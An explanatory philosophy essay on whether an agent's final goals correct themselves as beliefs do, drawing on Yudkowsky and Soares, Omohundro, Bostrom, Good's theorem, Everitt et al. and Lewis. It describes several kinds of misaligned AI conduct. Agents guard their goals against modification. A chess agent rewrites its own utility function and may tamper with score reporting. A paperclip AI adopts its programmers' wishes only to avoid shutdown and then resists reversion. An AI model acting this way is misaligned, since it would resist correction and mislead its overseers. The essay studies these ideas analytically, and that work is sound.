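# Are an Agent's Goals Self-Correcting in the Way Its Beliefs Are?

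## The claim that beliefs correct themselves and goals do not

Agents have beliefs about how the world is and goals for how they want it to be. People revise both. They may learn that a train leaves earlier than they thought, or come to care about something that didn't interest them before. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a change in what someone cares about can correct a mistake, as a change of belief about the train can. The question also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If goals correct themselves, a capable AI system that starts with a bad goal might replace it with a better one, but many writers on alignment think it would not.

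In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that beliefs correct themselves and goals do not. Their example is an AI that keeps making wrong, overconfident predictions about the results of biology experiments. It will probably want to fix this, because predicting well would help with almost any goal it could have. If the AI also wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will see on reflection that having this goal leads to 300-metre cheesecakes, which is what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares call the goal "self-endorsing". A human onlooker may consider both the bad predictions and the cheesecakes defects, but the AI would consider only the bad predictions a defect.

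Surely something so clever would get bored of cheesecake? Yudkowsky and Soares answer by asking why a parent does not "break free" of loving the memory of a daughter's birth. The parent does not feel trapped, and neither would the AI. They also point to the history of our own species. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, yet people who reflect on what they want do not resolve to spend their lives in sperm and egg donor clinics. They would rather love a few children, and they judge by the values they already have. An AI that reflected on its goals would do the same with whatever values it had. (The two authors grant that human values change in messier ways than this, sometimes right down to what a person ultimately cares about. Their claim is about what to expect by default from a mind of a different build.)

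### Correction by training and correction by reflection

Three years before the book, Yudkowsky drew a contrast that sounds the same. It is point 21 of *AGI ruin* (2022), his numbered list of reasons to expect that attempts to align very capable AI will fail, and MIRI hosts a copy. Questions about what the environment is like have, he writes, something like a single answer, and a simple training process will shove a system towards it. When a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". When the system's whole way of forming beliefs is broken, the fault shows up in the loss, the number that measures how badly the system did, and gradient descent repairs it. (Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step so as to bring the loss down.)

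A choice of utility function, which for now can mean a choice of what to aim at, has "unbounded degrees of freedom". A system can do exactly what its trainers reward in every case they try and still aim at something else in other cases, and no conflict with the facts exposes the difference. Natural selection, for example, optimised human ancestors very strictly for relative reproductive fitness alone, yet their descendants flew to the Moon without making fitness their aim.

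The cheesecake argument and point 21 make different claims. In the cheesecake argument, the agent would do the correcting, but it examines its own goal and finds nothing wrong. In point 21, an outside training process would do the correcting, and an error is a gap between what the system aims at and what its designers intended, regardless of how the system judges its own goals.

Either claim could be true without the other. Trainers who tested widely enough might find the cheesecake goal and train it away, even if the system saw no fault in it. Or training might miss a bad goal, and the agent might later find its own reasons to drop it. So evidence on whether training corrects goals does not settle what an agent would do on reflection.

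Yudkowsky says that there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning different sets of goals that an agent would keep if it reflected on them. He is making a claim about reflection and also summarizing the cheesecake argument. Philosophers call such a state a reflective equilibrium, in which the agent's judgements and principles fit together and further reflection doesn't change them.

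### Which goals are in dispute

A belief represents the world as being a certain way. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, calls it a purely representational attitude, because saying that Ana believes it will rain doesn't imply anything about whether she would like it to. Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. According to the EA Forum's entry on credences, if all of Ana's evidence suggests a 73% chance of rain, her credence in rain should be 0.73.

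A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it serves another goal. Suppose Ana wants to stay dry for its own sake and wants to take her umbrella only because it will keep her dry. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly the agent prefers them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes three outcomes: being dry with nothing to carry, being dry with an unwieldy umbrella, and being wet. Let Ana's illustrative utilities for these be 10, 7 and 0.

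The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will follow. Taking the umbrella gives Ana a utility of 7 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 0 = 2.7, so she plans to take it. Then she checks a rain radar, sees nothing coming, and lowers her credence in rain from 0.73 to 0.1. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 9, so she drops the goal of taking it.

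Ana has revised a goal in light of evidence, and nobody in this debate denies that agents do this. Her utility function, however, is the same as before she looked at the radar. On the standard theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain, new information changes an agent's expected utilities but not its utilities. Bostrom (2012) makes the same qualification in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns and resist changing only its final goals, so the dispute is about final goals.

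Ordinary language makes this easy to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people use "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin, though hardly anyone wants to give penicillin for its own sake. Someone who learns that the infection is viral and stops wanting to give penicillin has corrected a belief about medicine. Many stories about people who learned to want better things may also describe corrected beliefs.

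### The argument for goal preservation

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, an idea Bostrom named "goal-content integrity". The argument is that an agent chooses among actions by judging how well each would serve its current goals. If it can modify itself, one of those actions is changing a final goal. If it makes the change, its future self will work for something else, and its current goal will probably fare worse. Its current goal therefore gives it a reason not to make the change and to stop anyone else from making it.

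In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro asks his audience to picture an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. Judged by its original goal, this is worse than if the agent had stopped working, because it now acts against that goal. The talk also shows how concern for the future can make a system both eager to improve its thinking and wary of changing its goals. Improving its algorithms or learning faster makes it perform better for the rest of its existence, while subtly altering its goals makes it behave badly, from its current point of view, for just as long.

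Both writers list exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent that faces threats might deter its enemies by giving itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and letting them see that desire. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

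These exceptions weaken the contrast between beliefs and goals less than they appear to. In each one, the agent changes a goal because its current goals, taken together, favour the change, not because anything has shown the old goal to be mistaken. The compassion case comes closest to correcting a mistake, since an agent that wants to be compassionate and isn't does fall short of a standard, but that standard is another of its own goals.

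The strength of the argument is still disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory and finds a bias towards preserving one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

Bostrom's paper also introduced the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows that some goals may be irrational in a richer sense, and maintains only that an agent could have them and still be very clever. (He notes that Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis, and that the thesis can do without it.)

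*Orthogonality*, another of the MIRI resources, argues for the thesis with a story about titanium cubes. A person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family can work out how to make them in quantity, and doesn't quit because the work is dull. The machinery that works this out could drive action directly in another mind, one with no family to feed or wage to earn. Such a mind might ace a written ethics exam, but its answers would not influence what it did.

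The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from there to a claim about which minds are likely, and people make a similar move from "possible" to "lasting". Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, use the thesis, with some help from Hume, to predict that a system at or above human level will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless". That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from orthogonality alone. A brilliant maker of giant cheesecakes could be possible and still be unstable. Bostrom himself remarks that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Showing that the cheesecake goal would last requires the argument for goal preservation, or something like it.

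### What self-correction requires

"Self-correcting" is a loose expression, and it helps to break it up. A state of an agent, such as a belief or a goal, is self-correcting if it meets four conditions:

1. There is a standard that the state can fail to meet.
2. There is a signal when it is failing.
3. There is a process that moves it towards the standard.
4. The agent has a reason of its own to run that process.

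Ana's belief about the weather meets all four. Its standard is the truth, so her credence is more accurate the closer it is to what happens. After she checked the radar, her credence in rain was 0.1. On the doorstep she sees dark clouds that she did not expect, which are a signal that something may be wrong. Rain falling on her would be a clearer signal.

The process is conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. Her new credence in rain after seeing the clouds is her old credence in rain given clouds. Suppose she thinks that clouds like these come before 80% of wet afternoons and 10% of dry ones. Then her new credence is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.47. Leaving the umbrella is now worth only 5.3 to her, against 7 for taking it, so she goes back inside for it. She runs the process because she wants to stay dry and an accurate credence helps.

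If the afternoon stays dry, though, the clouds will have led Ana further from the truth. Her reason also depends on having something at stake. Bostrom observes that information has no value to an agent who knows it will never affect a decision, and the clouds would hardly matter to Ana on a day when she was staying indoors.

Training and reflection differ on the fourth condition. Gradient descent can hold a network's predictions to a standard, register the errors and reduce them without the network having any reason to want this. According to Point 21, training does not do as much for goals. The cheesecake argument is about the agent's own reasons, but it also implies that the only standard the AI has for judging its goal is the goal itself, which the goal cannot fail.

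Agents use their current beliefs to guide their future beliefs, so the common point that they do the same with goals doesn't by itself show that goals are different. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs "will use their current preferences to guide their future preferences", as though this were what sets goals apart. But Ana did the same with her credences when she interpreted the clouds using her old opinions about clouds and rain. She did not control the clouds, though, so they could count against what she already thought. If final goals really are different, it has to be because nothing outside the agent can count against them in the way the clouds could count against her belief.

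A goal can also change without being corrected. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the same MIRI resources, describes drug addiction as a spiral of self-modifications, each reinforcing the last, from which some people are never willing or able to turn back. The addict's goals have changed, but hardly anyone would say that they were wrong before and are right now. Beliefs can change in this way too. A blow to the head might convince Ana that it will rain, and even if she happened to be right, the blow would not have corrected anything. A change is a correction only if the earlier state was failing some standard and the change happened because of that failure.

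Bostrom's example of parenthood is harder to classify. Someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Afterwards the parent will probably say that the change was for the better. Omohundro's book-loving agent would quite possibly say the same after an arsonist had altered it to enjoy burning books. An agent judges its new goals by those same goals, so we would expect it to approve of them whether or not anything was wrong with the old ones.

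## Why an agent has reason to improve its beliefs and keep its goals

An agent can use its current beliefs and goals to judge whether looking at new evidence, or letting a final goal change, would make things go better or worse. It should almost always expect things to go at least as well if it looks at evidence that takes no time or resources to get, but it should usually expect them to go worse if a final goal changes. Much of the case for treating beliefs and goals differently rests on these two expectations, and each holds only under certain conditions.

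### The value of free evidence

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose a prize worth 100 to Ana is in one of two boxes, and she may open only one. Her credence is 0.6 that it is in box A and 0.4 that it is in box B. If she chooses now, she will open A, and her expected utility is 60. But she can first run a free test that points to the right box 90% of the time, wherever the prize is.

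Ana's probability that the test will point to A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If it does, her credence in A will rise to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93, and she will open A. If the test points to B, which has probability 0.42, her credence in B will rise to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, and she will open B. She follows the test either way, and it is right 90% of the time, so choosing after the test is worth 90 to her. She would give up as much as 30 to see the test result first.

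The general proof is short. An agent who chooses now has to pick one act to cover every possible result of the test. An agent who waits can pick a different act for each result. She could still pick the same act whatever happened, and then she would expect exactly what she expected without the test, so waiting is never worse. In symbols, with *e* for the possible results and *a* for the available acts:

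max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*) ≤ Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of EU(*a* given *e*)]

The two sides can be equal. If the test were right 55% of the time, a result pointing to B would raise Ana's credence in B to just 0.45, so she would open A whatever the result. With her starting credences, a test is useful only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

Good's result applies to evidence, not to every change of belief. Suppose someone offers Ana a pill that will convince her that the prize is in B. She would then open B, which by her present credences is worth 40, while opening A is worth 60, so she refuses the pill. The test might well leave her believing in B too, but she welcomes it because it is more likely to point to B if the prize is there than if it is in A.

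### The same calculation for goals

An agent that values only tulips might expect to grow tulips worth 100 to it if it keeps this goal. If it comes to value roses instead, it will dig up most of the tulip beds, leaving tulips worth 10 by its current goal, so it has reason to keep that goal. The new garden might be worth 150 by the standards of the new goal, but the agent doesn't count this value because it now sees none in roses. This example adds numbers to Omohundro's argument for goal preservation.

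The change from tulips to roses is much more like the pill than the test. Ana refuses to have a belief implanted for the same reason that the tulip agent refuses to have a goal implanted, so the reluctance to undergo arbitrary changes applies to beliefs as well as goals. But Ana can also change her beliefs in a way that she expects to improve her choices by her present standards, even though she can't tell in advance what she will come to believe.

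What would the equivalent of the test be for a final goal? It would have to be something more likely to turn the agent towards roses if roses were the better thing to want. But the tulip agent has no credence in "roses are the better thing to want" for a test to raise. It just wants tulips. (An agent that is uncertain about its own utility function is in a different position.)

### Present utilities, future utilities and foresight

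In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out what happens if an agent doesn't judge the future by what it wants now. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will have at the next step. It can make any such modification at any time, which is more than a real system could do. They compare three ways of calculating the value of a choice.

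A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a modification will affect its later behaviour. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now, whatever it does to itself. With the garden figures, they come out like this:

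| Agent | Value of keeping the tulip goal | Value of switching to roses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps its goal |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 150 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |

The hedonistic agent can go further than roses and adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. In the model, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so this change gets it the maximum possible total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it make this change by typing a command. After that, it doesn't need to win at chess, only to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

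The ignorant agent has no such aim, but it may wreck its own goals by accident because it sees no difference between a modification that would ruin its later choices and one that would leave them alone. According to the paper, agents are typically ignorant in this sense if their world model leaves out the possibility that their actions affect themselves.

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps working towards its original goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy that it adopts will also choose optimally by that function, in the situations it actually reaches. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some observation that it thinks possible. Sticking with the old policy then has a higher expected utility, so the agent doesn't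 adopt the new one. A realistic chess player would leave the command alone because typing it would lose games. (It might still tamper with the program that reports the score, which the theorem doesn't rule out.)

They rightly call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utilities. The comparison adds to the informal argument by showing that goal preservation depends on both foresight and the use of present utilities. A very clever agent could lack the second feature, and whether an AI system would have it depends on how people build or train the system.

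The hedonistic agent can also be described as having preserved its goal perfectly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss an AI that turns out to prefer raising its internal measure of success to achieving what the measure was for. They think it is better to say that we were wrong about its final goal, which was always a high reading on that measure. By that description, the hedonistic chess player never cared about chess for its own sake. By either description, nothing has corrected the goal, because the agent moved to the utility function that was easiest to satisfy and would have done the same if its original goal had been admirable.

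### A bad prior endorses itself too

Ana's 90 is what she expects given her own beliefs. Ben has the same credences about the boxes but is convinced that the test points to the wrong box 90% of the time. He is just as keen to run it, because he plans to open whichever box it doesn't point to and so also expects 90. Good's theorem applies to him exactly as it applies to Ana. But if Ana is right about the test, Ben's plan will find the prize only one time in ten. If she is also right about the boxes, he would have won six times in ten by ignoring the test and opening A.

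An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before it sees the evidence. Ben uses his prior to judge the policy of updating from that same prior, and unsurprisingly he approves of the policy. The tulip agent approves of its love of tulips in much the same way, so self-approval can't be what distinguishes goals from beliefs.

More evidence can correct Ben's belief about the test. Suppose he plays repeatedly and sees after each round where the prize was. If he starts with 1% credence that the test is right 90% of the time and 99% credence that it is wrong 90% of the time, each correct result multiplies the odds in the test's favour by 9. Three correct results in a row raise those odds from 1:99 to 729:99, which brings his credence that the test is reliable to about 0.88. If he had started with a credence of exactly 0, no run of results could have changed it, because multiplying zero odds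 by 9 still gives zero.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). It concerns two agents who see the same growing stream of observations and conditionalize on all of it. If their priors agree about which events have probability 0, a condition called mutual absolute continuity, each agent can be certain that their forecasts will merge. The largest gap between their credences in any future event will shrink towards zero. By the same mathematics, an agent's forecasts will approach the true chances with probability 1, provided that its prior didn't give probability 0 to anything that has a real chance of happening.

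The condition requires more than that both agents give nonzero probability to every finite sequence of observations. Suppose Dana is certain that a coin is fair, and Eli spreads his credence smoothly over every possible bias. Both give nonzero probability to every finite run of heads and tails. But Dana gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being exactly a half, while Eli gives this probability 0 because a half is only one point on a continuum, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If the coin in fact lands heads 70% of the time, Dana will go on predicting 50% forever. Even when agents satisfy the condition, the theorem doesn't limit how long they can take to agree. It also covers only observations, so people can disagree permanently about two theories that predict all the same observations.

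Evidence also often takes effort and resources to gather, so an agent may decide that it isn't worth having. Everitt and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal agent, one that chooses optimally given its prior, may explore too little and keep a wrong model of the world. Designers can force it to explore, for example by making it sometimes act at random. But this will typically lower its expected utility by its own estimate, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It would be switching off a process that corrects its beliefs for the same reason that it protects its goals.

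So beliefs correct themselves only under certain conditions, but utilities have no counterpart to merging, however favourable the conditions. If the tulip agent and a rose-loving neighbour garden side by side for ever, with priors that satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, they will come to agree about frost and about which bulbs will rot. Evidence changes the credence in a hypothesis according to how probable the hypothesis made that evidence. Valuing tulips doesn't make one kind of weather more probable than another, so no frost can count against it. Their growing agreement about the facts might even sharpen the conflict, since they will now both want the same sunny bed.

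Dana's stubbornness also differs from the tulip agent's. Dana can't learn that she is wrong about the coin, but she is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on her credences, and if she bets on the coin she will lose money that she wants. The tulip agent loses nothing it cares about by continuing to get tulips.

### When other agents can see what an agent wants

A final goal can put an agent at a disadvantage if others know about it. Miller and colleagues develop the exception that Omohundro and Bostrom allowed for threats. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips promises Alice a reward if she plays Nice instead of Mean. Nice is worth 50 paperclips to the AI, and the reward would use up 20. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI has no reason to give her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she plays Mean and the AI gets nothing. If the AI could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking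 its word, she would play Nice and the AI would end up with 30 paperclips. It would therefore get more paperclips with a utility function that isn't only about paperclips.

This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see its utility function. A good reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose. But Miller and colleagues notice that the ability to self-modify weakens reputations, because an AI that cheats today can win back trust tomorrow by changing its utility function. An AI far stronger than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its utility function.

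They also describe a paperclip maximizer that changes its goal to give equal weight to its programmers' wishes, so that they won't turn it off. Later it becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, but its new goal gives it a reason to resist changing back. It even uses considerable computing resources to look for any mechanism its earlier self may have planted to restore the old goal.

In the most competitive environment that Miller and colleagues consider, many AIs of similar strength struggle to survive. Each gains a slight advantage by giving up a little of its original goal for one that makes other AIs treat it better, until all the survivors want nearly the same thing. This looks a little like a merging of utilities. Miller and colleagues argue for this convergence but don't prove it. Even if they are right, the goals converge because of how other powerful agents respond to them, and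 those agents could easily respond well to a visible appetite for revenge.

Beliefs have the same sort of exception. In a case Gallow calls Pay for Ignorance, an agent named Sia wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor has already given her 100 if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and she can give up 90 now to avoid learning what it predicted. Sia is an evidential decision theorist, meaning that she chooses the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If she knows the prediction, she will see no point in handing a paperclip back. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she will end up with nothing. If she stays ignorant, she will hand one back, because doing so is a sign that she has the 100, and she will end up with 9.

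So Sia gives up 90 paperclips to avoid information that she could have had without giving up any. If she could commit to a plan, she would do better still by keeping the 90, handing back the one and finishing with 99. Good's proof assumes that what the agent will do with the evidence has no bearing on how likely each outcome is. A predictor makes this assumption false for beliefs, much as Alice makes the equivalent assumption false for goals.

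### Agents that make mistakes, and agents that fear improvement

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent never makes an error in optimizing. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. They find that self-modification can make it lose roughly ε/γ^(t−1) by step *t*, until it has lost everything. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, it could lose about 1 out of a possible 10 by step 45, and the full 10 before step 70.

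The reason is that the agent discounts the future. A disaster 44 steps ahead counts for only about a hundredth of what it would count for now, so an agent that lets through errors worth 0.01 can let through a modification that will do 100 times as much harm 44 steps later. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly.

Agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, slightly wrong utilities or the wrong discount factor don't deteriorate like this. With the same figures, the loss is at most 0.2 for an error of ε in the utility function and about 1.65 for an error of ε in the beliefs, and neither loss grows with time. Such an agent keeps doing what is best according to its almost correct beliefs and preferences, and it won't make a modification that looks harmful by them. This is reassuring about drift, but the slightly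 wrong utility function never improves. When the careless optimizer's goals do change, they change by mistake, and nothing steers them towards better ones.

An agent careful enough to avoid such slips may also have reason not to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that an improved AI may not share the original's goals, in which case the original has the same reason to fear it as humans have to fear AI. This is a reply to the usual view that an AI will want to become more intelligent because intelligence helps with almost any goal.

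He supposes that designers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It could train a more capable successor on the same reward, but the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The designers would get more paperclips, but the first AI would have a powerful rival that doesn't care about bending. The first AI can't easily copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to read. Even exact copies of the AI might compete with it, if each wants *itself* to bend as much metal as possible.

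Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on which abilities it acquires first. Salib thinks seeing the danger is easiest, self-improvement is harder, and aligning a more capable successor is hardest. An AI that gained these abilities in that order would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved the alignment problem. An AI that solved alignment early would have no need to wait. One that could improve itself before it saw the danger would do so until it saw it.

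Salib's argument brings an agent's reason to improve its beliefs into conflict with its reason to keep its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that makes bad predictions about biology to want to fix the fault. But if the only way to fix it were retraining that might also change what the AI wants, the AI might prefer to go on predicting badly. This conflict is narrower than Salib's title suggests. An agent can read the results of a biology experiment without retraining anything, and Salib allows that some improvements, such as faster hardware, carry less risk. His argument undermines the assumption that an agent can always upgrade the machinery behind its beliefs and leave its goals as they were.

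### How often would a random agent keep its desires?

So far we have known what each agent desires. Gallow asks what we should expect from Sia, now a superintelligence, if we know nothing about her desires. He treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks which choices those desires would make rational.

In his simplest case, Sia decides whether to keep her desires and will later choose between *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will choose *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about whether she gets *a* or *b*. Half the time she prefers *a*, so changing her desires makes no difference to her. The other half of the time she prefers *b*, so she keeps her desires to make sure she chooses it. She therefore never has a positive reason to change them.

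Gallow also lets the agent care about the change itself. She might, for example, prefer getting *a* after changing her desires to getting it without changing them. Changing now leads to one outcome, while keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two others. He concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the chance is two in three, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and she can reach two of them only by keeping her desires. By the same reasoning, if she had nine options to choose from later, the chance would be nine in ten.

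Sia's advantage comes from having someone later who will choose what she now wants, which is also the tulip agent's reason. But the result concerns one simple kind of decision, and Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face. In some of them, she has to give up her goal to achieve any of it. Suppose her only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as she can, but pressing it replaces that goal with the goal of pressing the right button, and pressing the right button restores the original goal.

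Gallow expects the bias towards keeping desires to carry over to many other decisions. He finds no general bias towards any other item on Bostrom's list of convergent means, including survival, acquiring resources and cognitive enhancement. He stresses that being more likely than not to do something is far from being certain to do it, and that his random draw represents our ignorance about Sia rather than how anyone would actually produce an AI.

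### Does an agent that drops a goal fail at anything?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Defenders of goal preservation want a conclusion that holds for any capable agent, including one that never assesses its ends by reasons, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. In Southan, Ward and Semler's view, an agent that drops a goal never violates means-rationality, because it hasn't failed to achieve the goal while it still has it, and it no longer has the goal by the time it fails.

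They claim that an agent that drops its goals isn't being instrumentally irrational. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, or that doing so can be perfectly rational, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

The main reply uses a simplified version of one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so leaving it alone isn't irrational. According to the reply, she made her mistake on the first day, when she still had the goal and chose not to do something she knew was necessary to achieve it.

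Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure on the first day that she will lack something she needs on the second, for example by throwing away her only brush. They make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself, because without the brush she would want a blue wall on the second day and fail to get one, whereas without the goal she never fails at anything she is trying to do at the time.

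This answer is flawed because an agent can be means-irrational and still achieve her goal. Someone who wants to catch the nine o'clock train but is still in bed at 8:55 is irrational, even if the train is an hour late and she catches it. Her mistake is not taking the means when she needed to. If this account of means-irrationality is right, it doesn't matter that Marian will have stopped caring by the time the wall goes unpainted.

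The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends", which leaves open whether staying committed to an end counts as one of the means. Many philosophers hold that a person can satisfy this requirement either by taking the means or by giving up the end. Someone who plans to run a marathon but won't train for it is incoherent, and she can fix this by giving up the marathon. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and argues that having a goal is not a reason and does not provide one. If he is right, Marian's wish for a blue wall gives her no reason to press the button or to pick up the brush.

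The timing objection works only if means-rationality requires an agent's means to fit whatever goals it has at each moment, and doesn't also require it to carry those goals forward. The reply assumes that a goal is a preference about how the world turns out, including on days when the agent will want something else. The tulip agent's comparison of 100 with 10 depends on this assumption, as does everything that Everitt and colleagues prove about realistic agents. The assumption seems natural for anyone who wants a wall to be blue, rather than just to succeed at whatever they happen to be doing. But it concerns what kind of goal an agent has, and it doesn't follow from means-rationality.

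If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, it wouldn't be irrational for Marian either to let her goal lapse or to press the button and keep it. Their objection would remove a reason for an agent to resist changing its goals, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to change them or a standard by which wanting the wall blue was a mistake.

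## Lewis's argument against treating desires as beliefs about the good

The tulip agent can't test whether roses are the better thing to want, because it has no belief about this for a test to change. But suppose that wanting something just is believing it to be good. Then an agent that wants tulips believes that tulips are good, and evidence could lower its credence in this. Williams (2010) notes in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that a change in the degree of such a belief would automatically be a change in the strength of the desire. Goals would then be as self-correcting as beliefs about goodness are.

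The philosopher David Lewis argued against the most obvious way of tying desire to belief, which is to hold that some beliefs bring desires with them. On this view, anyone who truly believes it would be good to help an old lady across the street must want to help her. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel, Lewis defends the theory, taken from Hume, that "we are moved entirely by desire". He turns the opposing view into an equation and derives a contradiction from it.

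### From the thesis to the contradiction

The equation is the Desire-as-Belief thesis. For any rational agent and any proposition A,

V(A) = C(A is good)

Here V(A) is how desirable the agent finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is the agent's credence. For simplicity, Lewis assumes that things are either good or not good. He also leaves open what goodness is. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, "A is good" could mean only that A would satisfy the agent's considered desires, so people who don't believe in objective values may also want the thesis to be true.

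Lewis calculates desirability with a formula from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. The desirability of a proposition A is an average of the values of the different ways A could come true, each weighted by the agent's credence in it given A. Suppose someone else planted a flower bed for Ana. She values red roses at 1 and white roses at 0, and thinks that if roses grow there, the two colours are equally likely. The desirability of roses is then 0.5. If she learns that roses will grow, it is still 0.5, because she had already assumed they would grow in working out the average. Lewis assumes that learning A never changes the desirability of A, an assumption called Invariance.

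According to the thesis, V(A) equals C(A is good) before Ana learns A, and equals her earlier C(A is good, given A) after she learns it. By Invariance, V(A) is the same both times, so the two credences must be equal. The truth of A must therefore be no evidence either way about whether A is good. Since the thesis is about all rational agents, this must remain true whatever they might learn.

Let A be the proposition that roses will grow in the bed. Suppose Ana starts with equal credence in the four combinations of A being true or false and A being good or not good. A neighbour who knows what is in the soil and is an excellent judge of gardens then tells her that A is true, or that it would be good if it were, or both. Ana conditionalizes, so she rules out the case where both are false and divides its credence equally among the other three.

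| | Before the news | After learning "A, or A is good" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that A is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Credence that A is good, given A** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By the thesis, roses now have a desirability of 2/3. If Ana then learns that they will grow, their desirability has to fall to 1/2, but under Invariance it can't change. She can't keep the thesis, Invariance and conditionalization all at once, and Lewis gives up the thesis.

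Other news can make the two credences differ in the opposite direction. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, consider an agent who learns that A is not both true and good. With Ana's starting credences, her credence that A is good would fall to 1/3, and her credence that A is good given A would fall to 0.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, think it would not help to weaken the thesis so that desires only had to be close to beliefs about goodness, or proportional to them, because the gap can be very large. If Ana had started with only a 2% credence that roses would grow, the neighbour's remark would have raised her credence that they were good to 0.98 and left the conditional credence at 0.5.

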